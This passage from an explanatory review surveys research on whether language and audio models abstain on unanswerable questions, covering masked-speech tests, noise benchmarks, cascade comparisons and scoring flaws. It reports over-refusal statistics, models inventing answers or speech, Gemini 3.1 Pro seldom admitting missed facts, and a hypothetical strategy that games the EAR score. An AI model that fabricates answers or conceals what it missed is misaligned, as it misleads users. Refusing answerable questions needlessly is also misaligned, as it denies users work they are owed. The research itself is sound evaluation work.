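| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 86.5% | 86.0% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 74.1% | 73.0% | 96.4% | 89.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 83.2% | 78.0% | 78.7% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 86.7% | 84.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

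Correct abstention was only 0.5 to 5 points lower at the longest length than on average. The average includes the longest text, so the drop from the shortest length is probably somewhat larger, but none of these models declined nearly as much as GLM 4.6. Gemini did about as well with a million tokens as overall. The longer versions also kept more of Balzac's characters and events, so the amount of related material probably grew too. The added length and related material together had little effect on these models.

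Other evidence suggests that whether the text contains material related to the question matters more than its length. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested four models on legal questions with five kinds of insufficient text. The models correctly refused 95.0% of the time when the text was random passages, compared with 81.9% across all five kinds. If each kind counted equally, the other four averaged about 79%.

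*ClinTraceBench* made a similar comparison with patient records, using a search to select the five visits most similar to the question. This cut the average input from about 5,900 tokens to 3,200 but barely changed how often models abstained. Under the lenient scoring, abstention was 83.2% with the selected visits and 83.8% with the full record. It was higher, at 93.0%, with only the last visit, which was often unrelated to the question.

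Related material can lead to a false answer without supplying it, although the formula for false matches assumes that it supplies the answer. Wang and colleagues found that slightly over half of the genuine false answers with the full record were made-up values. They conclude that the models mostly invented plausible details rather than confusing one visit with another, but their breakdown doesn't separately count values copied from other visits. A record full of lab results may make a lab result seem like the natural reply.

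Missed evidence can explain only some false answers. A model can't overlook a potassium level that the record never gives, but it can overlook a passage that corrects the question, such as a note that the doctor cancelled the test, and then accept the false presupposition that the test was done. Evidence can also be lost before the model processes it, for example if a patient's history exceeds the model's input limit or a recording runs past the 30 seconds that some audio encoders take in at once.

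A model that overlooks facts in a text can also seem better at recognising unanswerable questions than it is. With the longest text, an instruction not to make anything up raised GPT-5-mini's correct abstentions from 73% to 90%, but the share of stated facts it found dropped from 89% to 72%. In another test with this instruction, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili concentrated ten facts around the middle of the text. GPT-5-mini found none of them and abstained correctly on every unanswerable question, apparently because it had stopped finding anything.

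To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would ask the same unanswerable questions, keep the related passages fixed and add only neutral text. Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *One ruler to measure them all*, came close to this with book texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They inserted four sentences, each giving a "magic number" for a different word, and asked for the number of a fifth word. The four near matches stay the same as the text grows. However, the main results average this task with four answerable ones, so they don't show how length affected false answers. For one of the answerable tasks, Kim and colleagues report that allowing the reply "none" made models miss numbers that were there, especially in longer texts. No published study seems to measure how length alone changes the false-answer rate.

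## Spoken questions with the key words masked

Speech can lose essential information more easily than a document. A cough, a dropped connection or another voice may obscure a single word, which may be the answer. People usually ask the speaker to repeat it, which linguists call conversational repair. A survey of twelve languages, cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), found that people begin a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

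Huang and colleagues tested whether audio-language models do the same. In one of their recordings, a speaker says they really like Miami and asks which city the other person likes most. The other person replies, "Boston is my favorite city." Four models received the recording and a written question asking which city the second speaker likes most, and all answered "Boston". When noise covered that word, Audio Flamingo 3 answered Miami, DeSTA2.5-Audio answered Michigan, GPT-4o answered Paris and Gemini 2.5 answered London.

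### How the masking works

Huang and colleagues make two altered versions of each recording:

1. They align the words with the audio to find when each word starts and ends.
2. For the unanswerable version, they replace the stretch that contains the correct answer with white noise. The rest of the recording stays the same, including its length.
3. For the answerable version, they transcribe the recording with Whisper, a speech recogniser, and label each word's part of speech. They then pick one function word at random, such as "the" or "you", and replace that with noise instead.

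The answerable version of the Boston recording masks the "you" in "which city do you like the most", a word that isn't needed to answer the question. Human listeners verified that the other version was unanswerable.

The answerable version is meant to catch models that reject any question containing a burst of noise. It does this only partly, because function words tend to be short, so a model could still use the length of the burst to tell which version it has received.

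### C, R and the EAR score

The prompt asks the model to answer the question based on the audio and does not mention abstaining. Two numbers summarise the replies.

**C**, for competence, is the share of answerable recordings that the model answers correctly. It covers both the original recordings and those with a masked function word.

**R**, for repair, is the average score on the unanswerable recordings. GPT-4o gives a reply 1 point if it asks for the missing words or says that they are missing, half a point if it is a generic refusal such as "I don't know", and nothing otherwise, even if it is a lucky guess. If a model asks for the missing word in 20 of 100 recordings, says "I don't know" in 10 and names a city in 70, its R is (20 + 5) / 100, or 25%.

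The Evaluability Awareness and Repair (EAR) score is the harmonic mean of the two:

EAR = 2*CR* / (*C* + *R*).

On short conversations like the one about Boston, Gemini 2.5 had a C of 99.5 and an R of 63.0, so its EAR was 2 × 99.5 × 63.0 / (99.5 + 63.0) = 77.2. EAR is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number. Qwen2.5-Omni had a C of 77.3 and an R of 1.0 on the same conversations, so its EAR was 2.0, whereas an ordinary average would have been 39.

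A model can earn the full point without attempting a repair in the everyday sense of asking someone to repeat a word. In a similar conversation about favourite foods, noise covered the word "steak" and the same four models declined to answer. Audio Flamingo 3, for instance, replied that the food was "not mentioned in the audio". Huang and colleagues present these replies as good examples, although none of the four models asked to hear the word again.

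R can differ from the abstention rate because a generic refusal earns only half a point. GPT-4o's R of 25.4 could mean that it abstained on 25.4% of the recordings and identified the missing information every time, or that it gave a generic refusal on 50.8%.

EAR can also reward a crude strategy. Suppose a program answered every original recording correctly and reported missing audio whenever it detected a burst of noise. It would fail on every recording with a masked function word, so its C would be 50%. But its R would be 100% and its EAR would be 66.7, higher than any model in the study except Gemini 2.5. Reporting C separately for the recordings with a masked function word would reveal this strategy.

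### Results for seven models

The short conversations come from What Do You Like? (WDYL), a dataset introduced in *Just ASR + LLM?* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,000 synthetic conversations in which a man and a woman name their favourite food, drink or city. The other recordings are 40-second extracts from Wikipedia articles read aloud. They come from SLUE-SQA-5, a dataset introduced in *SLUE Phase-2* (Shon, Arora and colleagues, 2022), and Huang and colleagues used 1,000 of its questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

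| Model | C: WDYL | C: SLUE-SQA-5 | R: WDYL | R: SLUE-SQA-5 | EAR: WDYL | EAR: SLUE-SQA-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5 | 29.1 | 37.7 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 15.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 70.3 | 51.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 53.5 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 39.5 | 14.2 | 27.7 | 23.7 | 32.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 40.6 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 17.8 |
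| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 43.8 | 25.4 | 36.2 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 65.7 | 63.0 | 11.2 | 77.2 | 19.1 |

(The paper prints 5.0 for Baichuan-Omni's EAR on WDYL, but its C and R give 5.9.)

Five of the seven models answered more than 70% of the WDYL questions correctly but had an R below 26. A model's accuracy on such questions is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when the answer is missing. Even the two best results include many failures, though all seven models date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones may do better.

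Qwen2-Audio had the second-highest R on WDYL, at 37.7, but it answered only 5.5% of the answerable questions correctly. A model that picked one of the two favourites at random would get about half of them right, so Qwen2-Audio must have named neither most of the time. Its R may reflect a general tendency not to answer rather than an ability to detect the noise.

### Is missing information harder to notice in longer speech?

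Huang and colleagues conclude from the two datasets that longer and acoustically more complex speech makes it harder to recognise that a question is unanswerable. Gemini 2.5's results fit this best, since its R fell from 63.0 on WDYL to 11.2 on SLUE-SQA-5. Qwen2-Audio's R fell from 37.7 to 10.1.

The other models don't fit this pattern. R was higher on SLUE-SQA-5 for Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and GPT-4o, and almost the same for Baichuan-Omni. The average R of all seven models fell from 21.5 to 15.0, but without Gemini 2.5 it rose slightly, from 14.6 to 15.6.

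The half points could explain some of these changes. If GPT-4o abstained equally often on both datasets but named the gap more often on SLUE-SQA-5, its R would still rise. The drop for Gemini 2.5 is too large to come from the half points alone, because an R of 63.0 means it abstained on at least 63% of the WDYL recordings, while an R of 11.2 means it abstained on at most 22.4% of the SLUE-SQA-5 recordings.

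Gemini 2.5 did abstain much less on SLUE-SQA-5, then, but the datasets differ in more than length and acoustics.

| | WDYL | SLUE-SQA-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Short exchange between two synthetic voices | 40 seconds of a person reading |
| Subject | A speaker's favourite food, drink or city | Facts from Wikipedia |
| Could a model know the answer already? | No, the favourites were chosen at random | Often |
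| Audible wrong answer of the right type | The other speaker's favourite | Varies |
| How questions and recordings were matched | Written together from a template | Automatic search |

Memory is probably the most important of these differences. Shon and colleagues took their questions from five existing tests, and 44% of the test set came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. One question is what the Tower of London was originally used for. A model that learned the answer in training can still give it after the masking, but then scores zero for R. This could explain much of the drop for Gemini 2.5, although GPT-4o presumably knows a lot of trivia too and its R went up.

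Asking the same questions without any speech would show how many answers come from memory. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) ran this kind of test with a different model and a set of reasoning questions, replacing the spoken question with noise but leaving the written question in the prompt. Accuracy fell only from 57.9% to about 55%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.7%. The model's answers hardly depended on the audio. Huang and colleagues also leave the written question in the prompt, but they don't report a test without speech.

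A model might also work out a masked word from the rest of a 40-second passage. In WDYL, nothing else in the conversation points to Boston, but the name of a different city remains and could lead a model to the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues saw this happen in their original multiple-choice version. When the options omitted the correct answer but included the other speaker's favourite, two versions of a model called WavLLM almost always chose that favourite. When the options omitted both, they chose "None of the above" much more often. The models in that study also had trouble telling the two voices apart, so the presence of the other speaker's favourite was not the only cause of the errors.

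Some of the SLUE-SQA-5 questions may not have been answerable in the first place. Shon and colleagues used a search program to match questions to recordings whose transcripts contained the answer. But a passage can contain the right words without answering the question. People confirmed that the recording gave enough information for only 408 of the 2,382 test pairs, so at least 592 of the 1,000 questions that Huang and colleagues used had no such confirmation. This may be one reason C is so much lower on SLUE-SQA-5.

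The comparison shows only that two of the seven models reported missing words much less often on SLUE-SQA-5 than on WDYL. It does not show that length or acoustic complexity caused the difference, or that either has the same effect on models in general. Researchers could test this by placing the same WDYL exchange in longer or noisier recordings while keeping the question and the masked word unchanged.

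### Changing the type and width of the mask

Besides white noise, Huang and colleagues tried covering the answer in WDYL with silence, music or other voices. The scores changed, but according to the paper the ranking of the models did not. No type of mask was hardest for every model, which suggests that the models respond to different acoustic cues.

Widening the mask to cover some of the speech around the answer raised the EAR score of most models. Huang and colleagues conclude that models notice a gap more easily when it is obvious. A slight alignment error could also leave part of the answer audible, such as the first sound of "Boston", which might encourage a guess. A wider mask would remove that sound. Either way, the models' failure with narrow masks is not a fixed limit on what they can detect.

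Telling the models to transcribe the recording first and answer from the transcript made much less difference. Baichuan-Omni and DeSTA2.5-Audio improved modestly, but several other models hardly changed or got slightly worse. A transcript would help only if it showed that something was missing. If the model writes "London" where the noise was, the question will look answerable.

### Noise that leaves the answer audible

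Whether a question about a recording can still be answered depends on what is missing, not just how much. *AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) silenced 40% or 60% of each recording in randomly chosen pieces a tenth of a second long. On questions such as which animal was making a sound or what language someone was speaking, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell only from 65.9% to 58.8%. A dog can still be recognised from part of its bark, but in the conversation about Boston, removing one word made the question unanswerable.

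Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, make this distinction in a guide to testing voice assistants. If enough information survives the noise, the correct answer stays the same and the assistant should give it. If the noise removes essential information, the assistant should ask for it, unless something else in the recording or the conversation supplies it. They add that some changes alter the correct answer, as when an extra voice in the background changes the answer to "How many people are speaking?"

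*RSA-Bench*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), is a large test of realistic noise that does not separate these cases. It adds one to four sounds to clean speech from one of four scenes:

- a pasture, with cows, dogs, hens and sheep
- extreme weather, with rain, wind, thunder and wind chimes
- a classroom, with a ticking clock, typing, coughing and drinking
- the outdoors, with children playing, birds, a stream and footsteps on grass.

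Each added sound has the same average power as the speech. With *K* unrelated sounds, the noise therefore has about *K* times the power of the speech. On the decibel scale, the speech-to-noise ratio is roughly

−10 log₁₀ *K*,

which is 0 dB for one sound and −6 dB for four. The table shows how three models did with the outdoor sounds on spoken arithmetic problems and on questions about a spoken passage.

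| Model and task | Clean | 1 sound | 2 sounds | 3 sounds | 4 sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, arithmetic | 91% | 63% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Omni, passage | 81% | 81% | 81% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, arithmetic | 89% | 39% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, passage | 84% | 81% | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-Audio, arithmetic | 93% | 49% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio, passage | 87% | 86% | 86% | 83% | 79% |

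Zhang and colleagues interpret results like these as evidence that noise harms reasoning more than perception. But the two tasks also differ in how much of the speech they require. An arithmetic problem usually needs every number, so losing one can make it unanswerable. A question about a passage may need only one phrase, and the model may already know the answer. The passages come from the SLUE collection, and the scores are consistent with 408 questions marked out of five, so these are probably the 408 questions that people had checked. The checking may help explain why Qwen2.5-Omni scored 84% on clean speech here but had a C of only 53.5% in Huang and colleagues' test, as may the partial credit that marking out of five allows.

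The scoring treats every noisy problem as if it still had its original answer. A reply such as "I couldn't make out the second number" would count as a failure, just like a wrong total. *RSA-Bench* therefore shows how much accuracy the models lose, but not how often they give a false answer because a number is missing.

The timing of the noise matters as well as its power. With three added sounds, Qwen3-Omni solved 72% of the arithmetic problems in the classroom but only 18% outdoors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typing and ticking leave short gaps in which the speech can be heard, whereas children's voices overlap with the speech and resemble it.

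Filtering out the noise mostly lowered accuracy. Qwen2-Audio solved 62% of the arithmetic problems with one classroom sound added, but only 29% to 55% after noise reduction, depending on which of four programs processed the recordings. Such programs cannot recover a number that the noise has completely covered, and they can distort numbers that were still audible.

### Abstention as the noise gets louder

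A few studies do measure how often models abstain when noise removes the answer. Mousavi and colleagues either silenced recordings completely or covered them with white noise at a hundred times the power of the original sound (a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 dB), then asked three models multiple-choice questions about them. The table gives the range of results across three sets of questions, before any extra training.

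| Model | Chose an answer, silence | Chose an answer, −20 dB noise | Over-refusal, clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36–73% | 20–59% | 3–16% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 17–39% | 9–28% | 7–13% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Audio Flamingo 3 always chose an answer, much as it did when the list of options contained no correct one. On all three sets, the two Qwen models chose an answer more often in silence than in heavy noise. This is surprising, because silence contains no evidence, while a few sounds may still be recognisable at −20 dB. The result fits the finding that models respond differently to different kinds of mask.

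Models also invent speech when asked to describe silence. In *MECAT* (2025), a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni reported someone saying "I'm gonna be a daddy" in a silent clip. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported no speech in either of the two silent clips.

Both silence and −20 dB noise are extreme. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary listening by varying the volume of overlapping speech. In 96 English test cases, an essential fact is mentioned only in background speech while someone else talks in the foreground. The researchers mixed each case at seven levels, with the background speech between 8 dB louder and 8 dB quieter than the foreground. They recorded whether the model used the fact and, if not, whether it said that it had missed something.

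At the easiest level, three human listeners recovered the fact 98.5% of the time on average. At the hardest, they recovered it 15.5% of the time, so most of those cases were unanswerable by Huang and colleagues' definition. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the fact about as rarely as people did at that level, but its responses seldom indicated that it had missed anything. The counts below are calculated from the model's reported percentages.

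| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 96 cases | Background 8 dB louder | Background 8 dB quieter |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the fact | 60 | 15 |
| Missed it and said so | 16 | 5 |
| Missed it without saying so | 20 | 76 |

The share of misses that it admitted fell from 44.4% to 6.2%, but GPT Realtime 2.1 admitted about half of its misses (between 42% and 56%) at every level. Louder interference therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to admit a miss.

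Gemini 3.1 Pro's result seems to conflict with the finding that wider masks improve detection, since in both cases the answer became harder to hear. The difference may be that a long burst of white noise is an obvious interruption, while a louder voice supplies other words, so nothing sounds missing. The replies offer some support for this, as the share across three models that gave the prominent foreground fact instead of the background one rose from 6.9% at the easiest level to 18.4% at the hardest. Audio Flamingo 3 made the same kind of mistake when it answered "Miami".

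### After the model asks

Huang and colleagues score only the first reply, but asking for a missing word is useful only if the model then gets it. Noise that covers the original word may well cover the repetition too. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) has a speech recogniser ask about specific gaps, with questions such as "What did you say before 'so we'?" In that example, the recogniser also mistranscribed the speaker's reply, and the corrected transcript was still wrong.

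Ivry and colleagues therefore recommend following the conversation until the task is finished. In their example, someone asks a voice assistant to send a package to 15 Oak Street, and silence replaces the word "fifteen". The assistant succeeds if it asks for the number, understands the reply and places the right order, although the user has to take one extra turn. If the user gives up instead of replying, the assistant has avoided a wrong delivery but has not completed the task. If it guesses 15 without asking, it fails their test even though the package arrives.

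They also describe a harder case, in which noise makes "fifteen" sound like "fifty". The address then seems complete, so the assistant may not ask for clarification.

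## Mishearing or misjudging: audio models compared with transcription

An assistant that hears "fifteen" as "fifty" has misheard the address. If a caller asks for a package to go to Oak Street without giving a number, and the assistant hears every word but still sends it to number 15, it has misjudged what the caller said. A better microphone or speech recogniser can prevent only the first kind of mistake.

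A false answer alone doesn't show whether a model misheard the recording or misjudged what it established. Nesterenko and colleagues tried to separate the two with a cascade, a two-step system in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model answers from the transcript alone. If the cascade abstains on a question that an audio-language model answers, the recording must have contained enough information to show that the answer was missing. They reasoned that the audio model must then have misjudged what the recording established. But an audio model has its own encoder, which turns sound into numbers for the language model, and this encoder may lose words that the recogniser transcribes correctly. The cascade's success therefore rules out a bad recording as the cause, but the audio model may still have misheard it.

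The audio model was Qwen2-Audio, and the cascade combined the recogniser Whisper with the text model Qwen2.5-7B. Both systems received a recording and a written question. One prompt simply asked for an answer. The other told the system to use only the audio, and gave it a sentence to write if the audio lacked the information.

### Synthesized speech

The first test had 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions about 40 passages from Spoken-SQuAD, in which a text-to-speech program reads SQuAD paragraphs aloud. A language model wrote the unanswerable questions, and human annotators checked them.

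| System and prompt | False-answer rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, ordinary prompt | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio, told it may abstain | 17.5% | 61.7% |
| Cascade, ordinary prompt | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Cascade, told it may abstain | 2.5% | 6.7% |

In one false answer, Qwen2-Audio named Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Martin Luther's writings of 1521. Gutenberg had died in 1468.

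When told that they could abstain, the cascade answered 1 of the 40 unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio answered 7. That difference alone would be weak evidence, but the two systems differed much more in how often they refused answerable questions. Qwen2-Audio avoided false answers largely by refusing most questions, including 37 of the 60 answerable ones. The cascade could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the recordings seemed to contain the information Qwen2-Audio needed, and Qwen2-Audio's problem seemed to be judgement.

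### Human recordings

Nesterenko and colleagues then repeated the test with recordings of 40 people reading SQuAD paragraphs aloud. This time the questions came from SQuAD 2.0, whose crowdworkers had tried to make the unanswerable ones look answerable. The table shows the results for the prompt that allowed models to abstain, on 235 unanswerable and 141 answerable questions.

| System | False-answer rate | Over-refusal rate | Accuracy on answerable questions |
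|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69.8% | 0.7% | 79.4% |
| Cascade | 67.7% | 11.3% | 68.8% |

The cascade no longer had an advantage. It gave about as many false answers as Qwen2-Audio, refused more answerable questions and got fewer right. Whisper had garbled some of the names, writing "Ontario" for "Monterey" and "Can Balik" for "Khanbaliq", a medieval name for Beijing.

### The same questions in two voices

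Both the voice and the questions had changed between the two tests. To isolate the effect of the voice, Nesterenko and colleagues took 26 paragraphs for which they had both a synthesized and a human recording. They cut both versions to the same length and asked the same 214 questions about each, 126 of them unanswerable. The table gives the false-answer rates.

| System and prompt | Synthesized voice | Human voice |
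|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, ordinary prompt | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio, told it may abstain | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Cascade, ordinary prompt | 64.3% | 87.3% |
| Cascade, told it may abstain | 11.1% | 65.9% |

When told that it could abstain, the cascade gave false answers to 14 of the 126 unanswerable questions in the synthesized voice and 83 in the human voice. It abstained on 72 questions only in the synthesized voice and on 3 only in the human voice, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Qwen2-Audio's false-answer rate was about 6 percentage points lower with the human voice, which could easily be chance.

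Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the contrast to the recogniser, which they describe as the only component that differs between the two systems. But the systems also use different language models. For this reason, Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, warns against comparing Qwen2-Audio with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. Billa paired Whisper with each audio model's own language model. For the audio model Ultravox, this raised agreement with the cascade on common-sense questions from 0.65 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

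This objection doesn't apply to the change within the cascade. Its text model stayed the same and received only the question and a transcript, so the voice could influence it only through the transcript. The objection matters more for explaining why Qwen2-Audio's rate barely changed. Qwen2-Audio also had less room to get worse, because it already gave false answers to 79% of the questions in the synthesized voice.

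Part of the paper's original diagnosis survives, although the paper treats it as overturned. In the synthesized voice, the cascade abstained on most of the same SQuAD 2.0 questions that Qwen2-Audio answered, so the recordings contained the information needed to abstain. Qwen2-Audio also got fewer answerable questions right in the human voice than in the synthesized one (79.5% against 87.5%) without giving more false answers. Both results suggest that most of its false answers came from poor judgement, although a different language model might have judged better. The human recordings overturned the idea that transcribing the speech first would solve the problem.

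It is less clear why a poorer transcript made the cascade answer more often, not less. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell by 15 points, while its false-answer rate rose by 55. With a clean transcript, a text model can detect that a name in the question never appears. If Whisper has garbled several names, the model may treat one of them as the name in the question. Nesterenko and colleagues did not test this explanation.

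Transcription can also change the meaning of a spoken question. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) gives an example in which one wrong Korean character turned a question about the calendar of "the Qing dynasty" into one about "the first dynasty". The text model still had a passage about the Qing calendar, but it no longer had the speaker's original question.

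### Would a cascade do better in practice?

The 55-point effect may depend on the text-to-speech program, since Nesterenko and colleagues used only one. *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, cites mixed results from earlier research. In one study, recognisers ranked in the same order on synthetic speech from nine programs as on real recordings. In another, errors rose almost sixfold from synthetic to real children's speech.

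Studies of noisy speech also disagree about which kind of system is more accurate. Billa mixed speech with equally loud babble from other voices. A Whisper cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on tests of sentiment and common sense. Jung and Choi compared Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade built on nearly the same language model, using Korean questions mixed with recorded noise. The audio model had the higher F1 score without noise (0.85 against 0.81), and its lead grew in the heaviest noise (0.63 against 0.52). The two studies used different languages, types of noise and models, any of which could explain the conflict. Both used synthesized speech for these tests. They included only answerable questions, so neither measured which kind of system abstains better.

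Billa provides evidence that a system can recognise the words correctly and still misclassify them. On a news-classification test, Ultravox and its matched cascade chose the same wrong category in 96% of the cases where both were wrong. The transcript was correct in 81% of the shared errors. On sentiment, however, the transcript was faulty in 66% of the shared errors, perhaps because losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning.

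### Were the SQuAD 2.0 questions harder?

When the voice was synthesized and abstaining was allowed, Qwen2-Audio's false-answer rate was 17.5% on the model-written questions and 78.6% on the SQuAD 2.0 questions. The cascade's rate rose less, from 2.5% to 11.1%. Nesterenko and colleagues attribute Qwen2-Audio's 61.1-point increase to the source of the questions and most of the cascade's increase to the voice.

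They acknowledge that this comparison is less controlled than the one between voices, because the passages and the recording lengths also changed. Another problem is that Qwen2-Audio had become much more willing to answer questions of every kind. It refused 61.7% of the answerable questions in the first test, but in the synthesized half of the paired test it answered 87.5% correctly, so it can't have refused more than 12.5%. Much of the 61.1 points may therefore reflect this general change rather than the crowdworkers' skill at writing misleading questions.

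Some of the change may have come from differences in the answerable questions. Half of those in the first test required an inference from the passage, which may have encouraged refusals. The answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 all had answers stated in the recording.

### The 30-second window

A model can also lack a fact because it never received the end of the recording. Qwen2-Audio's encoder has 1,500 positions, each covering a fiftieth of a second, so it can process only 30 seconds. When Nesterenko and colleagues gave it recordings of 43 and 90 seconds, it kept exactly 30 seconds of each.

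The cut happens before the language model runs, so the model has no sign that the recording continued. Suppose a 45-second voicemail ends with a phone number and its recipient asks which number to call. Qwen2-Audio doesn't receive the number, but a cascade that transcribes the whole message does. If Qwen2-Audio says the number is missing, a test based on the full recording will count this as an over-refusal, even though the model correctly described its input. If it invents a number, it has misjudged its input, but the recipient may think it misheard the end of the message.

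Nesterenko and colleagues therefore cut the recordings in their later tests to 30 seconds and kept only answerable questions whose answers fell within that time. Their first test had used uncut recordings of 31 to 55 seconds, and Qwen2-Audio answered only 33.3% of its questions about stated facts correctly with the ordinary prompt, compared with 90.9% for the shortened synthesized recordings. They suggest that length caused the difference. But among the 24 questions whose answers they could find word for word in a transcript, only one answer came after the 30-second mark. Answers beyond that mark therefore explain little of the low score, and its cause remains unclear.

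The 30-second window may also have affected the masking tests by Huang and colleagues, which used 40-second Wikipedia recordings. Unless the researchers split the recordings, Qwen2-Audio would have missed the last 10 seconds, including any masked answer there.

### Testing hearing directly

*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests hearing with over 5,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds. Most of the speech questions are about details of a short recording, such as whether one word comes before another or whether a written transcript matches. Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 51% of the word-order questions, 51% of the transcript questions that tested for deleted words and 59% of those that tested for swapped words. These are yes/no questions, so the scores are close to what guessing would produce.

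The same model answered 79% of the SQuAD questions about human recordings correctly, so it can often pick out a fact. But it is poor at checking exact wording, and recognising an unanswerable question may depend on that check. For example, the passage about BSkyB's free service states a condition that the question denies.

*HalluAudio* also includes 364 speech questions with no correct answer. Of these, 192 ask what the speaker says in a recording that contains only noise, and the other 172 ask what a man or woman says when no such speaker is present. Ten of the 11 models scored below 9% on the noise questions. For one noise recording, Phi-4-Multimodal reported the words "and subscribe for more videos!" and MiMo-Audio reported "Thank you for watching!" The recording contained no words to mishear, and both phrases are common in online videos. Llama-Omni2 scored 99.9%, but it replied to this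 recording that it had no access to the audio, so its high score may reflect a habit of giving that reply rather than an ability to recognise noise.

The *HalluAudio* scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026), in *MISHAP-Bench*, had people label 1,000 replies to its questions and found substantially fewer hallucinations than its scoring program did. They explain that scoring only for a correct answer can penalise a reply that admits uncertainty or corrects a misleading question.

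Their own test includes questions that assume something false about a recording, such as how many times a cat meows when the only sound is a doorbell. The table shows how often two models made unsupported claims in reply to such questions.

| Model | Speech | Other sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 62.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 37.2% | 50.6% | 56.8% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did far better on speech, perhaps because the spoken words directly contradict the question's false assumption. The recordings were of human speakers, so a recent model can do much better on human speech than Nesterenko and colleagues' two systems did. But a language model wrote these questions, and they may be easier to recognise as unanswerable than questions from SQuAD 2.0.

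### Hearing without checking

Poor hearing doesn't fully explain the high rates for sounds and music. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked about the same absent sound in two ways. For a recording of ocean waves, they asked either whether seagulls were audible or how far away the seagulls seemed. Gemini 3 Pro accepted absent sounds unrelated to the recording in 10.9% of cases when asked directly and 59.7% when the question assumed they were present. The recordings were the same, so most of the additional false answers seem to come from a failure to check whether the sound was there.

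A model could also do well on direct questions by answering "no" to almost everything. Audio Flamingo 3 accepted only 1.9% of the unrelated sounds when asked about them directly, compared with 87.1% when the question assumed them. In *HalluAudio*, it correctly answered 84% of the questions about mismatched sounds, but only 27% of a separate set about whether a recording contained a given sound. Its result on the direct questions may therefore overstate how well it detects sounds.

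Mishearing can even make a model look better at abstaining. In *VoxMem*, Sethu, Holden and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on long histories of spoken conversation, after removing the evidence for some questions. On average, the models correctly abstained on 34% of the unanswerable questions about tone of voice or background sounds, but on only 20% of those about what someone had said. Yet on answerable questions, they did much better with words than with tone or background sounds. Sethu and colleagues conclude that the models often abstained because they couldn't use the sound even when it was there, not because they noticed it was missing.

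### Repeated answers to the same question

Nesterenko and colleagues also sampled ten replies from Qwen2-Audio to each of the 235 unanswerable questions about human recordings. All ten replies received the same verdict on 92% of the questions. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the replies differ in meaning, was no better than guessing at predicting which questions the model would answer (AUROC 0.506).

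They conclude that the model invents the same answer every time. The verdicts don't establish this, because any substantive answer to an unanswerable question gets the same verdict. The three cases below are hypothetical answers to the question about who printed Luther's writings.

| Ten sampled replies | Verdict on all ten | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg every time | False answer | Zero |
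| A different printer each time | False answer | High |
| "The audio does not say" every time | Abstention | Zero |

Semantic entropy gives the same score to a model that always names Gutenberg and one that always abstains. It can therefore fail to predict false answers even if some of the invented answers vary. With an AUROC of 0.506, it would have been useless as a warning here, but that figure does not measure how often Qwen2-Audio repeated the same invented answer.

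Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, report better results for semantic entropy. They compared five uncertainty measures on three audio models, also using ten samples per question. On AQUA-Bench, the multiple-choice test by Kuan and Lee, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83 for separating correct from incorrect choices on questions about sounds and music. This doesn't directly contradict the result for speech, because Nesterenko and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict whether a model would give a free-form answer to an unanswerable question. Kuan and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to free-form answers.

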